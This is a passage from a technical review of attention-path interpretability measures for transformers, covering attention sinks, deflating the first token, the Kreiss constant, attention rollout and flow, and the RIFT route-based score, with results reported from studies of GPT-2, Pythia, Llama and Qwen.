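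Complete collapse can't produce a low GTD. If every row of A is one-hot, every row of every power of A is one-hot too. The three discounts in each row of G then fall on one, two or three tokens, so GTD is between 0.67 and 0.86. For a score below 0.5, the squared entries of G must have a smaller sum than those of A. Because the entries of G add up to 2.439 times as much as those of A, this can only happen if the indirect weight is much more spread out than the direct weight.

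The mixed pattern in the table has this property. Each token in the first half attends directly to a single token but reaches all 128 in two hops. Indirect paths could hardly add more, yet GTD is only 0.09. Indirect entropy is more informative here, at 4.80 nats, which is close to the maximum of 4.85 and about twice the ordinary attention entropy. GTD can therefore be low even when indirect paths spread to many tokens, and can falsely suggest indirect paths when weight keeps landing on the same token.

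### Attention sinks

In language models, the token where attention concentrates, called the sink, is usually the first one, which is often a special start token. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) measures how strongly a token acts as a sink by the average attention it receives.

Sinks are very common in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. Across 170 texts, 46% of heads did so in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

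One explanation for attention sinks is that the weights in a row must add up to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) attributes this explanation to the researchers who first described them in language models. The first token is a convenient place for the weight because every later token can attend to it.

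Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect a model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. They derive an upper limit on how much a small change to token i can alter token j's final vector. To compute it, they multiply the attention weights along each path from i to j through the layers, add up these products, and multiply the sum by a constant. They treat residual connections as extra attention from a token to itself. If most heads put their weight on the first token, the paths between other tokens carry little weight and the limit is lower. In one head of Gemma 7B, the start token also had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing to the residual stream.

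Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare. The change spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors when they left out the start token, but leaving it out may also damage the model in other ways. In small models they trained with a start token always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. The models with longer contexts developed more sinks, and those with a context of 128 tokens had almost none. They expected this because a longer context allows more mixing.

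If this account is right, GTD scores sink heads nearly the opposite of how it should. A sink head moves little information between the other tokens, but the powers of its attention matrix look strong because the weight reaches token 1 and stays there. Without a causal mask, weight can leave a sink. *ASAP* (2026), which presents a pruning method based on sinks, still compares them to absorbing states, which a random process can enter but never leave. It makes this comparison because sinks receive more than an even share of the weight at every step.

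### Removing the first token from the score

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, provides an exact way to separate this effect from the rest of a causal attention matrix. Let P be the matrix that sends every token to the first one, so each of its rows is a one followed by zeros. Three facts follow:

- AP = P, because each row of A sums to one.
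- PA = P, because every row of P selects the first row of A, which the mask fixes at a one followed by zeros.
- P² = P, because the first token sends its weight to itself.

Let D = A − P, the deflated attention matrix. Then PD = PA − P² = 0, and likewise DP = 0. Squaring A gives

A² = (P + D)² = P² + PD + DP + D² = P + D²

Repeating the step gives, for any number of hops k,

Aᵏ = P + (A − P)ᵏ

P is the same for every causal head, so everything the model has learned is in D. D's one drawback is that its first column has negative entries. Entry (i, 1) of Dᵏ is Aᵏ(i, 1) − 1, the negative of the weight that hasn't reached token 1 after k hops. These entries count that weight a second time, so it is better to also leave out the first row and column. The remaining entries of Dᵏ equal those of Aᵏ and count exactly the paths that avoid the first token.

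Li doesn't use GTD, and there appears to be no published version of GTD with deflation, so the scores below are illustrative calculations for heads with 128 tokens and a causal mask.

| Head | GTD | After subtracting P | Also without row and column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.1 on itself | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 on the first token, 0.1 on the previous token | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
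| All weight on the previous token | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In the sink head, no path passes through a token in between, but the ordinary GTD is 0.88. In a row of its attention matrix, the weight on the first token rises from 0.9 to 0.99 after two hops and 0.999 after three, while the weight on the token itself falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then 0.001. Deflation leaves only the weights on the token itself, so the score falls to 0.01. The previous-token head does have a chain of hops, but without deflation it scores lower than the sink head.

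The second head also has a chain of hops, and after deflation it scores almost the same as the first. Its two-hop paths have a weight of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Suppose each token gives a share s of its attention to the first token and spreads the rest in a pattern that equals its own square once its rows are rescaled to sum to one. After deflation, GTD is 0.36 for s = 0.5 and 0.05 for s = 0.8. A low score may therefore reflect only a large sink, so an analyst should report s with the score.

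Deflation also discards every path that ends at the first token. This is harmless if that token is a start token with no content. But in the earlier three-token example, the only indirect path ran from token 3 through token 2 to token 1, so deflation would discard it.

Some sinks may also carry useful information. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, find that a sink can tag the tokens that attend to it. In Phi-3 Medium, tokens that attended to different sinks in layer 3 formed separate groups, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. Zhang et al. also construct a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. In layer 1, these numbers attend to the separator and pick up a tag, and in layer 2 the last token attends only to tagged numbers. Deleting the separator from the analysis would hide its influence on where layer 2 attends.

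They suspect that such marks come mainly from sinks later in the text, while the first token mostly switches heads off. If so, subtracting P would lose little, but it would leave the later sinks in place. If nearly all tokens after a separator attend to it and it attends to itself, GTD stays close to 0.86 even without the first token.

Whether the method works also depends on the type of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* explains that in masked diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several rounds, sinks can move or disappear between rounds. These models therefore have no fixed P to subtract. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights on actual tokens sum to less than one and AP no longer equals P. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) uses a different sink measure for these models. Leaving out the first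 row and column still works for GPT-OSS, because it requires only the causal mask.

### Comparing a head with shuffled copies

Even without the first token, GTD has no natural zero, so Li compares each matrix with a row-permutation null, a copy in which each row's weights are shuffled among the tokens that the row may attend to. Each row keeps the same weights, and therefore the same entropy, but the weights are assigned to random tokens. Any difference between the head and its shuffled copies must come from where the head attends.

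This comparison suits GTD because shuffling doesn't change any row's sum of squares, so ‖A‖² stays the same and only G changes. For the pure previous-token head, the expected score of a shuffled copy is about 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the head itself. Without the first row and column, the figures are about 0.73 and 0.66.

The copies score higher because some tokens happen to attend to themselves, so further hops stay on the same token. An orderly chain of hops can therefore lower GTD below its chance level, and an analyst should treat scores on either side of the null as possible signs of indirect paths.

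### The Kreiss constant

Li uses the deflated matrix D to measure how much repeated hops can amplify a difference between tokens before it dies out. Suppose each token holds a number and, at each step, replaces it with a weighted average of the numbers on the tokens it attends to. All the numbers usually end up equal to the first token's, and D describes how their differences from it change along the way. If many tokens attend to one token whose number differs from the first token's, that difference spreads to all of them, and the total difference grows for a while.

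The Kreiss constant puts a number on this temporary growth. For a matrix M, it is

𝒦(M) = the largest value of (|z| − 1) · ‖(zI − M)⁻¹‖

over all complex numbers z with |z| > 1, where the double bars stand for the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. (If there is no single largest value, 𝒦 is the limit that the values approach.) At some number of hops, the powers of M stretch a vector by at least 𝒦, and they never stretch one by more than e · n · 𝒦. As *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* explains, the constant is 1 for normal matrices, a class that includes all symmetric ones, as long as their powers don't grow. A large value means that differences can grow considerably before they fade.

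Eigenvalues describe only long-run behavior, so they don't show this growth. In a deflated previous-token head, all the eigenvalues are zero, but not all differences vanish immediately. With 128 tokens, some last for 127 hops because the last token needs that many to reach the first.

Deflation is essential for the Kreiss constant too, because without it the constant measures only the causal mask. Li proves that the constant of an ordinary causal attention matrix is at least √n, except in the trivial case where a later token attends only to itself. In the study, it was 11.314, the square root of 128, for every real and shuffled matrix.

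### What Li found in three language models

Li analyzed every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B on 128-token passages that each began with a start token. Each head had between 8 and 32 matrices, and Li compared each matrix with a shuffled copy.

| | GPT-2 | Pythia-410m | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 144 | 384 | 1,024 |
| Significantly below the null | 125 | 330 | 1,021 |
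| Significantly above the null | 12 | 38 | 2 |
| Correlation between excess over the null and previous-token attention | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Most heads amplify differences much less than their shuffled copies do. The typical Kreiss constant was about a third of the shuffled copies' value in GPT-2 and Pythia, and about a fifth in Llama. The strongest sink heads in GPT-2 had a constant of 1.00, the lowest possible value for a matrix of this kind. Li calls sinks "transient dampers" because they suppress temporary growth, which fits Barbero and colleagues' view that sinks limit mixing.

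Heads that attend to the previous token tend to have higher constants relative to the null. But the clearest example in GPT-2, a head that almost always attends to the previous token, had a constant of 9.63, compared with 9.12 for its null. Li points out that concentrated rows and the causal mask explain nearly all of that head's value. In Llama, only two heads significantly exceed the null, so the evidence for learned routing there comes mostly from the correlation.

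Two other GPT-2 heads stand out more. Their deflated matrices grew under repeated multiplication until they stretched some vectors by a factor of almost 16, after 19 hops in one head and 64 in the other. No shuffled matrix showed such growth beyond the first hop. Both heads amplify the contrast between the start token and the first word and spread it almost evenly over the text. However, these paths repeat a single head, so GPT-2 never carries out 19 or 64 such hops.

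Li also multiplied the average attention matrices of successive layers. Every layer has the same P, so the product minus P equals the product of the deflated matrices. Li found that a common eigenvalue-based estimate of the size of this difference was too small by a factor of 7 million to 130 billion. This is strong evidence against using eigenvalues to judge how long differences between tokens survive. However, the products leave out residual connections. Including them raised the remaining difference in GPT-2 from 0.0005 to 0.41.

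### Heads that change with the input

On ordinary text, induction heads mostly look like sinks because they attend to the start token when they find no match. Li therefore repeated the analysis on random token sequences, each appearing twice in a row. In GPT-2, the Kreiss constants of induction heads rose from 1.0–1.6 to 2.0–2.8. They also rose relative to shuffled copies of the new attention matrices, so more concentrated attention alone can't explain the increase.

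Heads with a stronger induction pattern tended to change more, with a correlation of 0.43 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in Pythia but only 0.18 in Llama. Previous-token heads, which were already active on ordinary text, showed no such increase. A score from ordinary text can therefore fail to reflect a head's main function.

Across 13 training checkpoints of Pythia-410m, the damping reached half its final strength after 8.4 billion tokens, well after the main circuits had formed. In 95% of the damped sink heads, the sink appeared before the damping or together with it. In a smaller Pythia model, the figure was 79%, below the 90% threshold Li had set in advance.

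### Removing the sink in Llama-3-8B

Li used Llama-3-8B to test whether sinks cause the damping. In many models, a few dimensions of the residual stream have values thousands of times larger than usual at the first token. Li held the three largest of these dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the network. Average attention to the start token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and row entropy rose from 1.37 to 3.84 nats. The typical Kreiss constant rose from 1.41 to 7.44, close to the level of the shuffled copies. Doing the same to three random dimensions made almost no difference.

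The attention weight removed from the start token spread over the text, while each token's attention to itself and to the previous token hardly changed. This is good evidence that the large values produce the sink in Llama and that the sink produces the damping. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the same intervention left the sinks in place, so those models must create them differently.

The experiment doesn't show that damping helps the model. It used only eight texts, and it raised all three models' losses from 3.2–3.8 to 8.3–14.1. A loss of 14.1 is worse than the loss from giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. GPT-2 and Pythia were badly damaged even though they kept their sinks, so the large values probably have other functions too.

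### Why a summary of one matrix can't identify the important heads

Finally, Li tested how well a head's behavior can be predicted from summaries such as entropy, attention to the start token, eigenvalues, the Kreiss constant and several measures based on the weights. Li set the criteria for success in advance and tested the predictions on heads that weren't used to fit the statistical model.

In all three models, Kreiss-type measures improved predictions of how long differences between tokens persist. They also helped identify previous-token heads in GPT-2 and Llama. But no summary could predict which heads matter most when removed, and the predictions explained essentially none of the variation in any model.

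GTD wasn't among the summaries, so this isn't a direct test of it. But GTD is also calculated from a single attention matrix, and there is no obvious reason it should succeed where a range of related measures failed. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on its connections to other heads, which its own matrix doesn't contain. A high GTD therefore shouldn't count as evidence that the model depends on that head.

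### A checking routine for within-head scores

An analyst can rule out most of the false signals described here with four steps, none of which requires changing the model.

1. **Deflate the matrix.** For a causal model with a start token, subtract P and leave out the first row and column of both A and G. Look for other tokens that attract attention from most of the text, because deflation doesn't remove them.
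2. **Compare with shuffled copies.** Shuffle each row of the original matrix, apply step 1 to the copy and calculate the score again. A hundred copies give a reasonable picture of the chance level. To test a claim about one pair of tokens, compare G(i, j) with the same entry in the copies.
3. **Report entropy beside the score.** Use the two numbers that Papamichalis and Ruane recommend, which are the sink's share and the entropy of the remaining weights. If these two predict the model's behavior as well as the path score does, the score adds nothing. Indirect entropy is also worth reporting, because it shows whether a low GTD comes from paths that fan out.
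4. **Use inputs that engage the head.** Repeated random sequences work for induction heads, and two-key lookup prompts are suitable for longer chains. Shuffle the matrices from each type of input separately, because a head's entropy can change as much as its routing does.

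## Tracing paths across layers

A single head's matrix doesn't show how that head interacts with others, which requires following attention from one layer to the next. Measures based on paths across layers have an advantage over powers of one matrix because the model does compute those paths. The two oldest measures, attention rollout and attention flow, did well in a small model without a causal mask. In current language models, they mostly track how early a token appears, and a score that keeps only the best path predicts the effect of replacing a token much better. It is still unclear whether that score finds indirect dependencies that direct attention misses.

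### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced both methods to estimate how much each input token contributes to a vector in a later layer. Both start with the same preparation of each layer l:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads to get one matrix, Aₗ.
2. Add the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection.
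3. Divide by two, so that the rows sum to one again. The result is Cₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I.

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices in order, from the last layer L down to the first:

R = C_L · … · C₂ · C₁

Entry R(i, j) is the sum, over every route from input token j to position i, of the product of the weights along that route. With two layers, R = ¼(I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁). The same four terms appear in the earlier expansion of a two-layer model, but here they omit the value and output weights and have equal coefficients.

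Attention flow treats each connection as a pipe whose capacity is its weight. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows, and routes that share a pipe must share its capacity. A standard maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest total flow between an input token and a later position. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the running time grows with the fourth power of the text length, so doubling the text makes the calculation take 16 times as long.

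They tested both methods on a small encoder that predicts whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. It had six layers with eight heads each and no causal mask, and it was right 96% of the time. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. They ranked the words by this change and compared that ranking with the ranking by attention from the CLS token, whose final vector the classifier uses. The table shows the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

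| Attention measured up to | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attention in that layer | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow do far better than direct attention. Abnar and Zuidema point out that the vectors in higher layers mix information from many words, so attention to a position there no longer means attention to the word that started there. But direct attention in the first layer reaches 0.69, almost the same as rollout's best result, so following indirect paths added very little to the best single layer on this task. Flow had a slightly clearer advantage when Abnar and Zuidema measured importance by gradients, with 0.61 against 0.53 for first-layer attention. On a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, no method scored above 0.14.

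### What rollout leaves out

Rollout leaves out value vectors, output weights, normalization and feed-forward layers, so it can't show whether the second head on a path uses the first head's output, and it makes the induction circuit look as if it relays information.

Averaging the heads also hides paths that run through heads with concentrated attention. Suppose a model has 12 heads per layer, and one head in each of two layers puts all its weight on the next token in a path. If the other heads put no weight on those tokens, the averaged matrices give each hop a weight of 1/12 and the whole path 1/144, before the residual connections reduce it further.

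Another limitation is that rollout gives the same scores whichever output the analyst wants to explain. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (*ATMAN*, 2023) considered this one reason why rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens, and they found that flow requires too much computation. Their method suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the change in the output.

The most common repair weights the attention matrices before multiplying them. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, describe the best-known version, Generic Attention-model Explainability (GAE), and list uses in medical imaging, genomics and audio. GAE replaces Cₗ with

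Āₗ = I + average over heads of (∇Aₗ)⁺ ⊙ Aₗ

Here ∇Aₗ contains the gradient of the chosen output with respect to each attention weight, the plus sign sets negative gradients to zero, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The gradient depends on the value vectors, output weights and feed-forward layers, and it differs between heads. GAE therefore accounts for most of what rollout leaves out, but only as a linear approximation around the current input. Like other gradient-based scores, it can also miss the influence of the first A in an induction circuit.

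Cui and Fan also find that multiplying gradient-weighted attention matrices across layers counts the same hops more than once. They built a linear model with three attention layers and weighted each layer's matrix by its gradients. In every layer, the weighted entries added up to the model's whole output, because the gradient for a weight in layer 1 already accounts for everything the later layers do with it.

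*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through both the attention and feed-forward parts, keeping the total constant at each layer. This makes it more complete than rollout, and it avoids multiplying attention matrices, but it scores each input token without listing the paths.

### Why early tokens score high

Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favor early tokens in models with a causal mask. The number of routes shows how strong this effect can be. A route from position s to a later position t moves forward a total of t − s places, and it can spread these places over the L layers in any way. The number of possible routes is therefore

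C(t − s + L − 1, L − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of n things. In a model with 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the previous token, about 348 million from a token 10 places back and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 places back.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, state the consequence as a proposition about a network in which all connections have equal weight. Early tokens then have many more parallel routes to the answer, so any score that combines all routes favors them. The argument is simple for each of three such scores:

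- **Sum over routes.** Every route has the same weight, so a token's total is proportional to its number of routes.
- **Maximum flow.** With at least two layers, t − s + 1 routes can run side by side without sharing a connection. The flow therefore grows by the same amount with each step back.
- **Effective resistance.** This measure treats each connection as a wire whose conductance is its weight, and calculates the resistance between a token and the answer when current can use all routes at once. Moving the starting token one place back adds wires to the circuit, and adding wires can never increase the resistance.

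Actual attention rows sum to one, so later tokens spread their weight more thinly. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, solves the case in which every token attends evenly to all permitted tokens. Without residual connections, the influence on the last token after H layers is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

where x is the relative position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. With one layer, the influence is the same everywhere. With two or more, it grows without limit toward the start. Residual connections add a separate spike at the last token, because its own vector passes straight up through the layers. The result is a U-shape, with the least influence in the middle.

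Chowdhury compared this prediction with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, measuring influence by how strongly the final vector responds to a tiny change in each input token. The predicted and measured rankings of positions had a correlation of 0.99. Early tokens therefore have more influence in an untrained network, so the early-token bias in rollout isn't purely an artifact. But influence in this model follows a smooth curve across positions, which doesn't show which word matters in a particular prompt. In the trained version of the same model, the U-shape remained but had sharp local spikes. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, the spikes appeared at the boundaries between them.

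### A score that keeps only the best route

Jin and colleagues avoid the counting problem by using only one route per token. Their score, Resistance-based Information Flow in Transformers (RIFT), treats attention weights as conductances, so a connection with weight c has a resistance of 1/c. A token's score depends on the route whose resistances have the smallest sum.

There is no need to list the routes. The algorithm starts at the answer position in the last layer, where the remaining resistance is zero, and works down one layer at a time:

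Dₗ₋₁(j) = the smallest value of 1/Cₗ(i, j) + Dₗ(i) over all positions i

Here Dₗ(i) is the lowest resistance of any path from position i after layer l to the answer. A low D₀(j) means that input token j strongly influences the answer. One pass through the layers scores every token, and recording the best i at each step also gives the path.

Here is a made-up example with four tokens and two layers, in which token 4 produces the answer. The weights already include the residual connections, as in rollout.

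| Token | Weight token 4 gives it in layer 2 | Its own weights on tokens 1 to 4 in layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40, 0.60, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.60, 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.60 |

For token 2, the route with the lowest resistance stays in place in layer 1 and moves to token 4 in layer 2. Its resistance is 1/0.6 + 1/0.2, or about 6.7. For token 1, the route with the lowest resistance goes through token 2, and its resistance is 1/0.4 + 1/0.2 = 7.5.

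| Token | Number of routes | Rollout | Flow | Lowest resistance | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 7.5 | Through token 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 6.7 | One hop, in layer 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 8.3 | One hop, in layer 1 |

Rollout and flow rank the tokens in numerical order, with token 1 first, while the lowest resistance puts token 2 ahead of token 1. Token 2 also has the single route with the largest product of weights, 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Token 1's four routes have products of only 0.03 to 0.10, but they add up to 0.30.

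Adding resistances also favors indirect routes more than multiplying weights does. Suppose a route has two hops, each with an attention weight of 0.2, and the residual connection again counts for half. Under RIFT's rule, this route is stronger than a direct hop whose attention weight is below about 0.11. If the weights were multiplied, the direct hop's weight would have to be below 0.04.

### Testing the scores by replacing tokens

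Jin and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of changing the input. They replaced a token with a random one, measured the effect on the answer, and repeated this with a second random replacement. The test used 576 prompts and four models: three versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and one Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. Most prompts were made-up lookup tasks in which the model had to find a letter in a list of records. The other 128 were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD.

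In all 27 of the main comparisons, which were chosen in advance, RIFT had a higher correlation with the replacement effects than the measure it was compared with. Its average correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across nine sets of prompts. Its lead over rollout, flow and a token's nearness to the answer ranged from 0.23 to 0.88. The table shows the results by task.

| Task | Prompts | Two replacements with each other | RIFT | Nearness to the answer | Rollout | Flow |
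|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lookup | 283 | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First-value lookup | 131 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Wikipedia questions | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The third column is a useful benchmark because two replacements of the same token have different effects. RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. RIFT scored a whole prompt in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds, while the replacement experiment took 4.4 seconds per prompt with the smaller Qwen3 model and flow took about 73 seconds.

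The early-token bias was as strong as the route counts suggest. In the Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from first to last in 383 of 384 prompts. Effective resistance did almost the same, and its correlation with the replacement effects was never above 0.14. The bias also appears within a few layers. When Jin and colleagues used only the first four layers, the correlation between effective resistance and nearness to the answer was −0.79. The correlation for rollout changed more slowly, from 0.59 after two layers to −0.66 after all 28.

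Depth isn't the only cause of the position bias. In a four-layer model trained on similar tasks, effective resistance had almost no position bias when the conductances came from gradients instead of attention. The paper concludes that the bias depends on how widely each token spreads its weight, because this determines how many routes carry a meaningful share.

RIFT's success comes largely from finding the right part of the text. On the lookup tasks, a marker that labels every token in the relevant records had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Because the marker uses knowledge of the correct answer, it isn't a competing method, but it shows how much of the correlation comes from separating relevant records from irrelevant ones. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation dropped to between 0.19 and 0.33. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first among 12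 candidates in 55 of 64 prompts on one model and 60 of 64 on the other, while the other three scores did so in at most 13.

The result also depends on the measure of influence. When two gradient-based measures were used instead of replacement, rollout matched or beat RIFT for two of the Qwen3 models. Replacement seems the better standard for most claims about dependence, because a gradient describes only tiny changes. Including the size of the value vectors in RIFT made little difference on the lookup tasks and slightly lowered its scores on the Wikipedia questions.

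These experiments used only the plain versions of rollout and flow. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, and a corrected version might do better. One such correction would divide each rollout score by the score the same position gets under Chowdhury's even attention. The deflation step for attention sinks also works on rollout's matrix product. But a correction for position can't recover the differences between heads that averaging removed.

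The prompts were also short (at most 307 tokens), every answer was a single token, and the largest model had only 4 billion parameters. It is therefore unclear how well the results apply to current frontier models and long documents.

### What the two-hop lookups show

The two-hop prompts are the most relevant to indirect attention because the model has to combine two records, such as "red = lamp" and "lamp = Q". RIFT's correlation of 0.68 on these prompts comes from only 34 prompts, all from two Qwen3 models. The relevant records also came right before the question, which is why nearness alone reached 0.50.

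It is also unclear what happened to the first record of the chain. Jin and colleagues give only an overall correlation for each prompt type, and a score could do well on that by ranking the second record highly. In the example, the test of an indirect path is whether the first "lamp" gets a high score and by what route. The model could use this record in two ways:

- The final position reads "lamp" from the first record and then uses it to find "lamp = Q". It attends to both records directly, so direct attention weights could reveal both dependencies.
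- A token in the second record collects "red" from the first, and the final position then finds the second record by matching "red". The first record now affects the answer through an intermediate token, and the final position may never attend to it.

Only the second case needs an across-layer measure. RIFT can distinguish the two cases because its algorithm also returns the best route, but Jin and colleagues describe the routes only for the token that contains the answer. That token's best route was a single hop to the final position in 94% to 100% of prompts across all tasks. In the Qwen3 models, the hop usually occurred at the same depth on lookup tasks, such as layer 20 of 28.

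This suggests that the answer itself usually travels directly, unlike in the k-hop construction of Sanford and colleagues, where other positions relay it. But we would also expect a direct final hop in both versions of the two-record lookup, so it isn't evidence against indirect influence from the first record.

Because single hops dominate, Jin and colleagues also scored each token by the strongest direct attention weight it receives from the answer position in any layer. Subtracting RIFT's lead over this score from RIFT's own correlations gives correlations of about 0.38 to 0.60 for the score, higher than rollout in all nine sets of prompts. Anyone who claims that rollout shows what direct attention misses should therefore compare it with the strongest weight in any layer, not only with last-layer attention.

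RIFT still beat the strongest direct weight significantly in eight of the nine sets. If every token's best route were a single hop and staying in place always carried the same weight, the two scores would rank tokens identically. RIFT's lead could therefore come from tokens whose best routes are indirect, or from differences in how much tokens attend to themselves.

The two-hop prompts don't appear to explain RIFT's lead. RIFT led by 0.20 on a set where they made up about a third of the prompts, and by 0.15 on a set where they made up about a fifth. It also led by 0.18 on a set that used the same model as the first but had only single lookups. A better test would place the two records far from the question and from each other, and report the first record's score and route separately.

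Other scores based on one route give similar results. The widest path, which rates a route by its weakest connection, tied with RIFT in four sets and was 0.04 to 0.06 behind in the rest. Multiplying the weights along the best route did significantly worse than RIFT in seven sets. Ignoring the extra routes seems to matter more than how the best one is scored.

### Rollout as a description of average influence

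Other recent work finds that rollout can predict influence very well, if the question is which *positions* matter on average. The fixed half-and-half mixture turns out to be its main weakness. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) showed that without residual connections, rollout in a causal model must collapse onto the first token as layers are added. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended this result to the mixture

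(1 − λₗ)I + λₗAₗ

where λₗ is the weight of attention in layer l. If the sum of these weights over all layers stays finite as depth grows, the influence of later tokens survives. If it grows without limit, rollout still collapses onto the first token. Any fixed positive weight leads to collapse, including the usual one half.

The half-and-half mixture is already a problem at ordinary depths. With 28 layers, it gives routes 14 attention steps on average. If attention is spread evenly, each step roughly halves the token position, so 14 steps are enough to reach the first token from anywhere in a text of a few thousand tokens.

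Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore estimate λₗ from the sizes of the vectors:

λₗ = (‖Xₗ‖ + ‖Uₗ‖ − ‖Xₗ₋₁‖) / (2‖Xₗ‖)

Here Xₗ₋₁ and Xₗ are the token vectors before and after the attention update Uₗ. For example, if the update is a tenth as large as the vectors and at right angles to them, λₗ is about 0.05. If that were true of all 28 layers, an average route would have about 1.5 attention steps instead of 14.

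They tested this on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. For each model, they used gradients to measure how much each position influenced the next-token prediction, then averaged the results over many texts. They compared the resulting profile with rollout's by calculating how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance averaged 62% of the text length for rollout without residual connections, 60% with the half-and-half mixture and 9% with the measured weights.

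Replacing tokens with blanks instead of using gradients supported the same conclusion. Rollout also correctly predicted, in all 24 comparisons, whether rescaling the attention updates inside six models would shift influence toward the beginning or the end. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections shapes the average profile.

But the profile doesn't show which words matter in a given text. For half the models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the causal mask and a fixed penalty for distance. Rollout still matched the measured profile closely, and for one model the distance between the two profiles was just 3%. A calculation that never uses the words can't reveal that "lamp" in one record depends on "red" in another. Herasimchyk and colleagues say that they aim to explain position bias, not individual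 inputs.

This also explains why their results are consistent with those of Jin and colleagues. Early tokens can have more influence on average over many texts even if the important token in a given lookup prompt can be almost anywhere. Jin and colleagues' replacement effects were nearly independent of position, so a score that mainly follows the average influence at each position was of little use there.

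Using measured weights for each prompt could still make rollout more useful for individual texts. This version would be worth including in a replacement test like the one for RIFT, preferably with separate heads.

### When all rows become the same

Without a causal mask, rollout has a different problem. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, studied transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other health data, with each variable as one token. They measured how different the rows of the rollout matrix were, using the Dobrushin coefficient:

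κ(R) = ½ · the largest value of Σⱼ |R(i, j) − R(k, j)| over all pairs of rows i and k

It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least two rows have no weight in common. In the trained models, it fell steeply with depth, although accuracy stayed about the same.

| Layers | Dobrushin coefficient | ½ to the power of the number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
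| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

With 11 layers, every token has almost the same row, so rollout gives nearly the same estimate of where each token gets its information. It therefore can't support a claim that one variable depends on another more than the other variables do.

The last column shows the coefficient we would get if every token had identical attention in each layer. Only the residual part would then keep the rows apart, and it would halve with each layer. The measured values are close to this, so the rows seem to be similar largely because attention and the residual are mixed half and half. With an attention weight of 0.05 in each layer instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give 0.36 for 20 layers.

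The common row can still indicate which variables receive the most attention overall. In the trained models, its distance from a uniform distribution was 0.13 to 0.16, compared with about 0.02 in untrained ones. Training therefore changes this row, even though the rows become similar for mostly mathematical reasons.

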